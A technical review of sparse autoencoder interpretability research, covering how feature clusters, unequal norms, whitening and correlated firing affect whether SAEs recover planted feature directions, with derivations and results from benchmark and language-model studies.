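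Circles can also appear without correlated features. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to tell in which direction one American city lies from another, showing it each pair of cities once so that no cities occurred together more than others. The network's representations still contained a map, because coordinates are useful for the task. Keeping only the directions that encode the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions lowered it to 22%. Either correlation or usefulness for a task could explain why the days of the week form a circle in Mistral, since days occur together in text and the model also does arithmetic with them.

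### Clusters that an SAE can make

Decoder directions are estimates, and the L1 penalty used to train an SAE can make them similar even when the model's own directions are not. Suppose a model stores two concepts along perpendicular directions $a$ and $b$ of length 1, and both are often active at strength 1. An SAE with a latent for each has an L1 penalty proportional to $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent along $a + b$ reconstructs the same activation with one coefficient of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. If the pair is common enough, the SAE reaches a lower loss by using a latent for the combination, which has a cosine of 0.71 with each of the true directions. Latents for overlapping combinations are also similar to each other. For example, the latents for $a+b$ and $a+c$ have a cosine of 0.5 even when $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all perpendicular.

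The many latents for "the" could arise because the L1 penalty pushes the SAE to combine features, such as "the" and "physics", that the model represents separately. Bricken and colleagues considered this possibility but thought that the model itself probably stores some combinations. With separate features, its prediction after "the" in a physics text would be the sum of "words that follow *the*" and "words common in physics", while a dedicated feature for "the" in physics texts allows a sharper prediction.

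An SAE can also turn a real structure into a cluster with too many latents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds? (2026)* finds that when a concept occupies a curve or surface, SAEs cover it with many local, partly redundant latents. The days of the week lie on a circle in a real plane, but the number of latents around that circle depends on the SAE.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measures this redundancy in published SAEs. It groups decoder directions into clusters, counts the dimensions needed to cover 80% of each cluster's variance, and divides the number of latents by the number of dimensions. The median ratio was 2.18 for GPT-2 and 1.67 for Mistral 7B. These ratios overstate the redundancy because the 80% cut-off inflates them. Even mutually perpendicular directions would score 1.25 in a cluster of five or ten, and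 1.5 in a cluster of six.

He et al. argue that wider SAEs do more than recombine the features narrower ones found. The wider SAE on Llama had a latent that fired only on Brexit, and the closest latent in the narrower SAEs covered historical movements in general.

### Letter prefixes in wider dictionaries

Very wide SAEs could help distinguish the two explanations of feature splitting. If the model packs related features tightly, their latents should stay close together as the dictionary grows. If the latents are close because they represent combinations of features, the closeness should fade once the SAE has enough latents to represent each feature separately.

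Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) report evidence for the second prediction in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every representation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions, and prove that, under certain conditions, larger SAEs recover more of the most common atoms. When an SAE has too few latents, or can use too few at once, it learns mixtures of atoms, which they call molecules.

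The main example is a family of features for text that begins with "a", "ab", "ap" and so on. A tiny SAE has one latent for the whole family. A medium-sized SAE has latents that each mix the general "a" direction with one particular prefix, but no latent for the whole family. A very wide SAE has a latent for "a" and a separate latent for each longer prefix.

Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on the output of Google's gemini-embedding-2, a model that turns a text into a single vector of 3,072 numbers. Across 231 pairs of latents for prefixes that start with "a", the median cosine fell from 0.144 at an SAE width of 32,768 to 0.008 at a width of 131,072. Two random directions in that space typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value, so by this measure the latents no longer formed a cluster at the larger width.

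The mixtures can account for cosines about as large as those given earlier. In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the "ab" latent contained 0.36 of the "a" direction and the "ap" latent contained 0.34. If the underlying directions are perpendicular, this shared part alone gives the two latents a cosine of about 0.12.

This result covers one family of features in one embedding model, a type of model trained to represent whole texts rather than predict the next token. Peng and colleagues suggest testing the internal activations of language models next. The wider SAE also had 128 active latents per input, compared with 64 for the narrower one, so the difference between them can't be attributed to width alone. When Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many active latents as the largest, the general "a" latent no longer disappeared at medium sizes, which suggests that sparsity was a large part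 of the cause.

They explain other reported clusters in the same way, including a group of latents for San Francisco landmarks in an Anthropic SAE with 34 million latents. They say that SAE was wide but allowed too few active latents. Nobody has trained the same SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty to see whether the landmarks separate.

### The limits of the evidence

Even a perfect SAE might not settle the question for features in a hierarchy. Suppose a general feature $p$ is active whenever a more specific feature $c$ is, and the two directions are perpendicular. An activation with $p$ at strength 3 and $c$ at strength 1 can be written in two ways:

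$$3p + c = 2p + (p + c).$$

The directions on the left side are perpendicular. On the right, the specific direction $p + c$ has a cosine of 0.71 with the general one, and two such specific directions would have a cosine of 0.5 with each other. Both sides use two latents and give the same activation, so the TopK objective favours neither. An L1 penalty favours the right side, where it is about 3.4 instead of 4. Peng and colleagues use the same identity to show that a hierarchy fixes a feature's firing pattern but not its direction.

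A wide SAE could also give nearly perpendicular directions for prefixes that the model really stores as a cluster around "a", by moving the shared part into the "a" latent. The fall from 0.144 to 0.008 is therefore compatible with both arrangements. To choose between them, researchers would have to study how the model's later layers use the features, as Engels and colleagues did for the days of the week.

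Days and months are the strongest evidence that feature directions are not placed at random, because the circles they form can be found without an SAE and the models use them. For the rest of a language model's features, nobody knows how many there are, what share have a close neighbour, or how small the angles within a group are.

The null models that Li and colleagues used shuffle labels or replace the finished decoder directions with random ones, so they can't show what training an SAE adds. The missing control is an SAE trained on synthetic activations built from random feature directions, with features that fire together as they do in text. If that SAE also produced lobes and a steep spectrum, those findings would no longer be evidence about the language model. SynthSAEBench already combines random directions with feature trees and correlated firing, so the test would need few additions,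 but its random correlations are weak and would have to be replaced with ones measured in real text.

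## Unequal norms and uneven angular spread

A dictionary can be uneven without containing clusters. Its directions may differ in length or crowd towards part of the space. Length is simpler, because it only has meaning together with the size of the feature's coefficient.

### Length and coefficient size

Doubling $d_i$ has the same effect on the activations as doubling every $c_i$. An SAE is trained only on the activations, so no training method can recover the two sizes separately. Their separate values don't affect the recovery scores, because cosine similarity is unaffected by length and correlation by scale. An experimenter can therefore give every direction length 1 and express all differences in strength through the coefficients, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do in SynthSAEBench.

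What affects training is a feature's energy, its average contribution to the squared length of the activations:

$$e_i = p_i \;\mathbb{E}[c_i^2 \mid \text{active}]\;\lVert d_i \rVert^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of inputs on which the feature fires. In SynthSAEBench the gap in firing rates, together with coefficients that average about 5 for the most common features and 4 for the rarest, makes their energies differ by a factor of about 1,250, although every direction has length 1.

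### Which features a narrow autoencoder keeps

Consider $N$ perpendicular directions of length 1 with uncorrelated coefficients, and an SAE with only $L < N$ latents. Suppose its sparsity limit is loose enough for all the latents it needs to fire. Every reconstruction is the bias plus a combination of $L$ decoder directions, so all reconstructions lie in a flat $L$-dimensional slice of the space. The best slice covers the $L$ axes with the most variance, as *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) proves for linear autoencoders. In this case the axes are the planted directions themselves, and the variance along $d_i$ is

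$$v_i = p_i\,\mathbb{E}[c_i^2 \mid \text{active}] - p_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[c_i \mid \text{active}]^2.$$

An SAE with one latent for each of the $L$ highest-variance features reaches the minimum loss, and its remaining error is the summed variance of the features it leaves out. A rare feature's variance is almost the same as its energy, so a narrow SAE keeps the most energetic features.

The order in which an autoencoder omits directions depends little on the loss. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares squared error with a loss that measures how well linear readouts survive compression. Under that loss, the penalty for omitting a direction levels off at 1 as the direction gets stronger, but it is still smallest for the weakest directions. Any other order has to come from something the simple analysis leaves out, such as sparsity, overlapping features or unequal firing rates.

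Sparsity does change the order. Suppose a feature always has size $c$ when it fires. Under an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, its latent outputs $c - \lambda/2$ and lowers the loss by $(c - \lambda/2)^2$ per firing, so the total benefit of the latent is

$$p\,(c - \lambda/2)^2.$$

When two features have equal energy (firing rate times squared strength), a latent for the strong, rare one lowers the loss more than a latent for the weak, common one. Suppose feature A fires on 1% of inputs at strength 10 and feature B fires on 25% at strength 2, so both have an energy of 1. With $\lambda = 1$, a latent for A lowers the loss by 0.90 and a latent for B by 0.56. With $\lambda = 4$, the reductions are 0.64 and 0. A TopK limit also favors A, because a latent for B takes up 25 times as many of the available places.

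Correlated coefficients also tilt the learned directions. Suppose a single latent has to cover two perpendicular features whose coefficients have variances $v_A > v_B$ and covariance $\kappa$. The best direction leans from A towards B by an angle $\theta$, where

$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2\kappa}{v_A - v_B}.$$

With a correlation of 0.2, the latent's cosine with A is 0.99 if A has three times the variance of B, but only 0.84 if A has 1.2 times the variance. Unequal energies therefore make a narrow SAE lose the weak features but learn cleaner directions for the strong ones.

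The features a sparse autoencoder loses may still matter to the language model. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) ranks directions by their effect on a model's predictions and counts how many each prediction needs. Eight directions are enough for 34% of tokens, but 39% need more than 128, including the typical rare token.

### More variable magnitudes in SynthSAEBench

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested the effect of magnitude. They kept the directions and firing rates fixed, gave every feature's coefficient the same standard deviation, and raised it from 0.5 to 10. Each SAE had an L0 of 25. More variable magnitudes raised the matched cosine score of every architecture and lowered its F1. Explained variance also fell at high standard deviations. Plain L1 SAEs had the best matched cosine score in that range, which the researchers could not explain.

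They suggest that high variance makes the directions more salient, while weak firings become hard to tell apart from superposition noise. A simple calculation supports the second claim. If the features are independent and their coefficients have mean 5, raising the standard deviation from 0.5 to 10 raises the mean squared coefficient from about 25 to 104. Typical interference on a reading doubles from 1.1 to 2.1, and about 8% of firings have a positive coefficient smaller than this interference.

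The definition of firing may explain more of the drop. SynthSAEBench sets negative coefficients to zero, which affects 31% of firings at a standard deviation of 10. The paper counts a feature as firing whenever its on/off indicator is 1, even if its coefficient has been set to zero. If the software follows that definition, no SAE could reach a recall above 0.69 or an F1 above 0.82 on such features.

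The tilt formula may explain why the directions are better. Suppose feature A fires on 10% of inputs, and feature B fires only on half of those inputs. One latent that covers both has a cosine of 0.85 with A when the standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.93 when it is 10, because the gap between the variances grows faster than the covariance. This assumes that the two magnitudes vary independently. In the benchmark's trees, a child's magnitude scales with its parent's, which raises the covariance and weakens the effect.

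### One direction with nearly all the variance

Real activations can be far more uneven than any of these settings. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component, the axis with the most variance, held 70 to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. Training produces this imbalance. The first component held 93% of the variance in layer 4 of Pythia-160M, but only about 4% in copies with random weights.

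The cause is massive activations, huge values that appear in a few coordinates at a few token positions. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token of each sequence, the axis's share fell from 97% to 4% in GPT-2 and to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B. A component present on about 1% of tokens had carried nearly all the energy. But in Qwen-2.5-7B the share stayed at 99.7%.

This imbalance makes explained variance misleading. Let $w_1$ be the dominant axis's share of the variance. SAEs reconstruct that axis almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies elsewhere, and

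$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the axis}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}.$$

An SAE on Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant axis unexplained.

The dominant axis also disrupts the directions the SAE learns. One latent along the axis can reconstruct it with a coefficient of 1. Two latents tilted 60° to opposite sides of the axis can also reconstruct it, each with a coefficient of 1, because their sideways components cancel. The TopK loss is the same in both cases as long as the SAE can spare an extra active latent. In five of the models, only 5 to 11% of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions reappeared in a second training run, compared with 47 to 63% of all latents.

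An L1 penalty breaks the tie because it is 1 for the single latent and 2 for the pair. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK loss on GPT-2 raised the share that reappeared from 6% to 95%. The same preference for aligned latents may explain why L1 SAEs did best on SynthSAEBench when magnitudes varied most, but nobody has tested this.

Delisle and Tan remove the dominant axis before training and add it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of latents that reappeared to between 73 and 99.5%. They had no planted directions, so they could not check whether the reproducible latents were also correct. SynthSAEBench could be adapted for that check by adding one feature that fires on 1% of inputs with a coefficient of about 1,200. By calculation, this feature would account for 95% of the variance, and the other 16,384 directions would not change.

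### Stretching a random dictionary

Changing lengths leaves every angle alone. To plant an uneven angular spread, an experimenter can draw random unit vectors $u_i$ and multiply them all by one matrix:

$$d_i = M u_i$$

The matrix stretches the space along some axes and shrinks it along others. Feature directions move closer to the stretched axes, and vectors already near those axes become longer, so the same step makes the angles uneven and the norms unequal.

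The typical cosine follows from the stretch factors $s_r$, the amounts by which $M$ lengthens each axis. Let $\lambda_r = s_r^2$.

1. A random direction has the same average squared component on every axis. After stretching, the average squared length of $d_i$ is proportional to $\sum_r \lambda_r$.
2. The dot product of two stretched directions averages zero, and its mean square is proportional to $\sum_r \lambda_r^2$, with the square of the same constant.
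3. Dividing the root-mean-square dot product by the average squared length gives

$$\text{typical cosine} \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}}{\sum_r \lambda_r} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_{\text{eff}}}}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_r \lambda_r\right)^2}{\sum_r \lambda_r^2}.$$

$D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension, or participation ratio. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) applies it to activations and describes it as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning* (2025) applies it to weight matrices, and it works just as well for a dictionary. The approximation is good when $D_{\text{eff}}$ is large.

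Without stretching, random directions in 768 dimensions have a typical cosine of 0.036. A stretch that reduces the effective dimension to 100 raises this to 0.10. If $M$ keeps 100 axes at equal strength and sets the other 668 to zero, the exact law for random directions in 100 dimensions applies. With 16,384 features, the nearest-neighbour cosine is then about 0.40 (an angle of 66°), compared with 0.148 for the unstretched dictionary. These figures are calculations, not published results. Other stretches with the same effective dimension give the same typical cosine, but their nearest neighbours can be closer or further away.

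The norms vary only slightly when the effective dimension is large, by roughly $1/\sqrt{2D_{\text{eff}}}$ of their average, which is 7% at an effective dimension of 100. An experimenter who wants energies to differ by factors of ten or a thousand has to create those differences through the coefficients.

Measurements on real SAEs suggest that the spread of decoder directions is moderately uneven. If the power-law spectrum that Li and colleagues found for decoder directions in Gemma-2-2B continued at the same slope over all 2,304 dimensions, the dictionary's effective dimension would be about 1,200. The typical cosine between two directions would then be 0.029, compared with 0.021 for random directions.

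### Uneven activations from a random dictionary

A stretched dictionary whose features all have similar energy produces uneven activations. The reverse inference fails. When the coefficients are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix of the activations is

$$\text{Cov}(x) = \sum_i v_i\, d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $v_i$ is the variance of coefficient $i$. The matrix depends on the directions and on the variances together, and either one can make it uneven.

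With 16,384 random unit directions in 768 dimensions and every active coefficient equal to 1, the activations have an effective dimension of about 734 if all features fire equally often. If ten features instead each fire on half of all inputs and the rest on 0.015% each, the ten carry half of the variance and the effective dimension falls to about 38, even though the directions are the same.

Firing rates can also hide an uneven dictionary. For example, a two-dimensional dictionary might have nine features that point almost along the first axis and one along the second. If the lone feature fires often enough to have nine times the variance of each of the others, the activations have almost equal variance along both axes.

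Uneven activations are therefore weak evidence of where a model's features point, and an experiment on angular spread has to control energy separately. For example, Choi and colleagues kept the feature directions random, so the large changes in recovery they found with uneven firing rates were effects of energy and frequency.

### Attention outputs and dead latents

Stretching occurs naturally in attention blocks. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Both add their outputs to the residual stream, the running activation that passes from layer to layer. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found that attention outputs fill only about 60% of their dimensions, while MLP outputs and residual streams fill about 90%. They trace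 much of the difference to the last matrix in the attention block, which corresponds to $M$ and weakens some directions of the combined output.

The percentages come from a different measure, the effective rank, which is the exponential of the entropy of the activations' singular values after they are scaled to add up to 1. The singular values are proportional to the standard deviation along each principal axis. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that entropy-based measures respond more than the participation ratio to a long tail of weak directions, and the two measures can differ greatly. The next table gives both for several stretches in 768 dimensions, assuming all features have equal energy.

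| Stretch factor on axis $r$ | Effective dimension | Typical cosine | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all axes | 768 | 0.036 | 100% |
| $r^{-0.25}$ | 404 | 0.050 | 96% |
| $r^{-0.39}$ | 103 | 0.10 | 89% |
| $r^{-0.5}$ | 32 | 0.18 | 79% |
| Equal on 100 axes, zero on the rest | 100 | 0.10 | 13% |

An effective rank of 90% is thus compatible with an effective dimension of only 13% of the space, so it does not show that residual streams are close to even. Wang and colleagues also dropped activations whose length lay more than five standard deviations from the mean, which removes the kind of extreme tokens that give Delisle and Tan's models their dominant axis. There are exceptions even on Wang and colleagues' measure. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the effective rank was 990 for the residual stream and 1,122 for the attention output.

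SAEs are hard to train on attention outputs. Wang and colleagues found that SAEs with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 32 had 85% dead latents on the attention output of layer 7 in Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6% on the residual stream. Effective rank cannot be the only cause of dead latents, because the residual streams of layers 15 and 23 have almost the same effective rank (3,611 and 3,634), but their SAEs had 27% and 0.1% dead latents.

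Active Subspace Initialization is a remedy that changes only the autoencoder's initial weights. It draws random decoder directions, projects them onto the strongest principal axes of the activations (768 of 4,096 by default), and copies the result into the encoder. In an autoencoder with 32,768 latents trained on attention outputs, the method cut the number of dead latents from about 16,100 to 4 and reduced reconstruction error by 5%. Projecting onto a random subspace of the same size made training worse, so the benefit comes from matching the subspace to the data.

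Wang and colleagues cut dead latents from 87% to under 1% in an autoencoder with a million latents by combining the initialisation with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a latent only when it fires. With the initialisation alone, many latents were still dead. It also helped little on a residual stream, and it failed when training began with many active latents and reduced the number gradually. Wang and colleagues do not establish how low rank causes dead latents.

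The lesson for planted tests is similar to that of mean-centring. An SAE that starts out badly matched to a stretched dictionary can fail for reasons other than an inability to tell the directions apart. An experimenter can distinguish these causes of failure by repeating the test with latents that start inside the active subspace.

### What whitening does to the angles

Whitening changes the data instead of the starting point. It subtracts the mean $\mu$, then rescales the principal axes until the variance is 1 in every direction:

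$$y = C^{-1/2}(x - \mu),$$

where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Each planted direction $d_i$ becomes $C^{-1/2} d_i$, so the angles change too.

When there are more features than dimensions, whitening can separate some pairs of feature directions and bring others close to a single line. For example, if three planted directions in two dimensions, $(1,0)$, $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, have coefficient variances of 99, 0.5 and 0.5, the activations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second. Whitening divides the first coordinate by 10, which turns $(1,1)$ into $(0.1, 1)$ and increases its angle with $(1,0)$ from 45° to about 84°. But $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, which were perpendicular, now lie almost along one line, with a cosine of −0.98.

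Whitening restores a random dictionary that was made uneven by a stretch. If there are many features with directions $M u_i$, where the $u_i$ are random, and no small group has most of the energy, then the covariance is close to a multiple of $M M^\top$. Whitening then recovers the original random vectors, apart from a rotation and a change of scale. For a random dictionary with ten dominant features, whitening mainly shortens those ten, by a factor of about nine in the example above, and leaves most other angles nearly unchanged.

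Whitening distorts a clustered dictionary. Two features 40° apart in a plane, with equal variances and uncorrelated coefficients, end up exactly 90° apart. When there are no more features than dimensions and none of the directions is a combination of the others, whitening makes all uncorrelated features perpendicular, whatever their original angles. If two features are correlated only with each other, with correlation $\rho$, their whitened directions have a cosine of $-\rho$. In this case the original angles are lost, and the whitened angles reflect how the features fire. With more features than dimensions, the effect is only partial. The members of a cluster all add variance along the direction they share, so whitening shrinks that direction and pushes them apart.

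An experimenter who trains on whitened data must therefore either whiten the planted dictionary before comparing it with the learned directions, or convert the learned directions back by multiplying them by $C^{1/2}$. The choice affects the score. Suppose the SAE in the example learns $(0,1)$ where the whitened planted direction is $(0.1,1)$. The cosine is 0.995 in whitened coordinates but 0.71 in the original coordinates, where the planted direction is $(1,1)$.

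### Whitening on language models

Sarawatula and Klindt (2026), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, first simulated two sparse sources mixed into two dimensions and tried every pair of candidate directions on a fine grid. Without whitening, the pair that gave the sparsest code was not the planted one. With whitening, the sparsest pair matched the planted pair after it was whitened too. This is a favourable case because two features in two dimensions are not in superposition, so whitening makes them perpendicular if they are uncorrelated.

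They then trained ReLU and TopK SAEs on middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B and scored them on SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs on real models. Probing measures how accurately a classifier can detect a concept from a single latent. The spurious correlation test checks whether switching off a few latents removes a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. Targeted perturbation checks whether switching off the latents for one class harms only the detector for that class. Loss preservation measures how well the language model still predicts text when it runs on the SAE's reconstruction. Higher scores are better on every test.

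| Score | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | TopK | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Loss preservation | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Probing | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlations | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening improved probing for both architectures and lowered both measures of reconstruction. On the last two tests it helped only the ReLU SAEs, and the changes for TopK were not statistically significant. The largest gain was 372% on targeted perturbation, where the starting score was close to zero. Even after whitening, the ReLU SAEs scored below ordinary TopK SAEs on those two tests.

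Sarawatula and Klindt suspect that whitening hurts reconstruction by giving noisy directions the same weight as meaningful ones. This explanation only partly fits their procedure. They undo the whitening on each reconstruction before computing the error, so high-variance directions still dominate the loss. In their setup, whitening affects the encoder's input and the sparsity penalty. Error in the covariance estimate may also contribute. For Gemma, they estimated the covariance from 32,768 activations, about 14 per dimension. Even if the true variance were the same in every direction, random-matrix theory predicts that a sample this small would leave the whitened variances differing by up to about a factor of three.

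In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) change the loss by multiplying the error in each coordinate by its own weight. Their analysis favours smaller weights for coordinates that mix more features. Computing the error in whitened coordinates would also reweight it, but based on the variance along the principal axes rather than on how many features a coordinate mixes.

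Delisle and Tan tested whitening with TopK SAEs on four models, undoing the whitening on the reconstructions before measuring error. Whitening raised the total error in all four. The unexplained share of variance outside the dominant axis fell slightly in GPT-2 and Pythia-1.4B, rose slightly in Gemma-2-2B and dropped from 32% to 20% in Qwen-2.5-7B. Some of the loss in explained variance from whitening may therefore come from the dominant axis alone.

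Evening out the other directions probably contributed little to the Qwen result. To avoid magnifying noise, Delisle and Tan added a floor of one ten-thousandth of the largest variance to the variance of every axis before rescaling. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the more than 3,000 axes other than the dominant one share about 0.1% of the variance, so their average variance is hundreds of times smaller than the floor. Whitening with that floor therefore shrinks the dominant axis and leaves the rest in nearly their original proportions. Removing only the dominant axis gave an error of 20%, almost the same as whitening.

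## What clustered directions do to recovery

Clustering gives each feature direction a few close neighbours but leaves most pairs nearly perpendicular, whereas stretching the dictionary slightly raises the overlap between all directions. When directions are clustered, an SAE can confuse a feature with its neighbour or learn one latent for both.

### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose two different codes, each with at most $k$ active features, produce the same activation. Subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. Directions that barely overlap can't cancel like this. If no absolute cosine exceeds the mutual coherence $\mu$, cancellation takes at least $1 + 1/\mu$ directions. A code with $k$ active features is therefore unique whenever

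$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* credits the mathematician Joel Tropp with a stronger result. Under the same condition, two standard algorithms are guaranteed to find the right features: L1 minimisation, and a version of Matching Pursuit that refits all its coefficients after every step.

In the SynthSAEBench dictionary before orthogonalisation, the closest pair should have a cosine of about 0.21. That gives a calculated recovery bound of 2.9, which covers inputs with at most two active features, while the average input has 34. Covering 34 would take a coherence below 1/67, or 0.015. No arrangement of 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions can achieve that, because the Welch bound sets the minimum coherence at 0.035. Clusters lower the recovery bound further, to 1.5 for a cosine of 0.5 and 1.06 for a cosine of 0.9, so it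 covers only inputs with a single active feature.

We can learn little about typical inputs from this theory, because the bound depends only on the closest of 134 million pairs and has to hold for every possible set of active features. A random dictionary has unique codes with far more active features than its bound guarantees. With probability 1, any 768 of its directions are linearly independent, so at least 769 of them are needed to cancel out, and every code with up to 384 active features is unique. The same holds for a clustered dictionary if each direction has its own random part.

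A unique code can still be unstable, meaning that a small error in the activation causes a large error in the coefficients. The error grows by a factor of at most $1/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$, where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines between the active directions. For 34 random directions in 768 dimensions, random-matrix theory gives a $\lambda_{\min}$ of about 0.62, which limits the growth to a factor of about 1.3. Two active directions with a cosine of $s$ have $\lambda_{\min} = 1 - s$, so the limit is 1.4 for a cosine of 0.5 and 3.2 for a cosine of 0.9.

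Average-case conditions concern typical sets of active features, not the worst one, so they depend on which features fire together. Suppose the benchmark's features formed clusters of eight and fired independently at equal rates. By calculation, only about one input in five would contain two active features from the same cluster, and instability would be rare however tight the clusters were. In language models, related features probably fire together much more often than that. A planted test with clusters therefore has to specify how features within each cluster fire together, as well as the angles between them.

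### One latent for two features

Even when the right code is unique and stable, training may settle on a dictionary that leaves some features out. Suppose two features have a cosine of $s$, each fires on a share $p$ of inputs at the same strength, and they never fire together. A single latent halfway between them has a squared cosine of $(1+s)/2$ with each. It loses the remaining $(1-s)/2$ of each firing's energy, so over all inputs merging costs

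$$2p \cdot \frac{1-s}{2} = p(1-s).$$

Merging also frees a latent. If that latent can serve another feature of the same strength that fires on a share $q$ of inputs, merging pays when

$$q > p(1-s).$$

At a cosine of 0.5, the other feature needs to fire only half as often as each feature in the merged pair, and at 0.9 only a tenth as often. For perpendicular features the condition is $q > p$, so merging them is no better than leaving one of them out.

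Merging $m$ features with pairwise cosine $s$ adds $(m-1)\,p(1-s)$ to the reconstruction error and frees $m-1$ latents, so the error added per freed latent doesn't depend on $m$. Each planted direction then has a cosine of $\sqrt{(1+(m-1)s)/m}$ with the merged latent. For ten features with a pairwise cosine of 0.9, that is 0.95, high enough for the merged latent to be mistaken for a recovered feature.

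When neighbouring features fire at unequal rates, the rarer one is more likely to be lost. If it fires on a share $p_2$ of inputs, far less often than its neighbour, merging the two into one latent adds only about $p_2(1-s^2)$ to the reconstruction error. That latent points almost exactly along the common feature, and the rare one is missing from the dictionary.

Features that fire together merge even more easily. When both are active at equal strength, the activation lies exactly along the line between them, so a merged latent loses nothing. Let $r$ be the share of one feature's firings on which the other also fires. If the strengths are constant, the condition becomes

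$$q > p(1-s)(1-r).$$

The next table gives the smallest $q$ at which merging is worthwhile, as a multiple of $p$. The row for a cosine of 0.15 corresponds to a typical nearest neighbour in SynthSAEBench.

| Cosine between the two features | Never fire together | Together on half of firings | Together on 90% of firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.085 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
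| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Perpendicular features that fire together 90% of the time merge as readily as features that have a cosine of 0.9 and never fire together. Merging also reduces the number of active latents, which lowers the L1 penalty or frees a place in the top $k$, so the true thresholds for features that fire together are even lower. An experimenter who plants clusters of features that also fire together therefore can't attribute a low score to the angles without varying the angles and the co-firing separately.

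### The spiked model

Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the main experiment on planted directions that lie close together. They gave every direction a share of one common vector $v$:

$$d_j = \frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v}{\lVert \sqrt{1-\rho}\,u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\,v \rVert}$$

The vectors $u_j$ and $v$ come from a normal distribution, and all directions share $v$. The cosine between any two directions is about $\rho$. The dictionary had 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, and each input had exactly 16 active features, chosen at random, with coefficients spread evenly between 1 and 3. Chaudhry and colleagues built dictionaries for five values of $\rho$ but reported results only for 0 and 0.9.

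They expected L1 SAEs to fail on close directions because the ideal L1 code becomes unstable there. An encoder that computes its output in one step can't follow the sudden changes, and training responds by switching the affected latents off. Their remedy is the adaptive elastic net SAE (AEN-SAE), which minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i f_i + \lambda_2 \sum_i f_i^2.$$

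The squared penalty makes the ideal code change more smoothly. The weights $w_i$ depend on a running average of each latent's activity, so the most active latents receive almost no L1 penalty.

At $\rho = 0$, all the architectures worked reasonably well. TopK had some dead latents, while the AEN-SAE had none but explained slightly less variance. At $\rho = 0.9$, ordinary L1 SAEs produced either dense or nearly empty codes, depending on the penalty, and almost all of TopK's latents died. Chaudhry and colleagues then trained the two main architectures on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, with 4,096 latents, and on layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B, with 131,072.

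| Data | Active latents, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, $\rho = 0.9$ | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Planted, $\rho = 0.9$ | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.680 | 0.632 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Pythia-70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.904 | 0.854 |
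| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.580 | 0.400 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

The AEN-SAE beat TopK on both measures only on the planted data. On Pythia its explained variance was 0.04 to 0.05 lower than TopK's, and with 16 active latents it had more dead latents. On Llama its explained variance was 0.18 to 0.31 lower. The comparison also makes TopK look worse than it would in ordinary use, because Chaudhry and colleagues trained the TopK SAEs without the auxiliary loss that practitioners normally use against dead latents. They left it out to equalise compute and to test whether their method could work without it.

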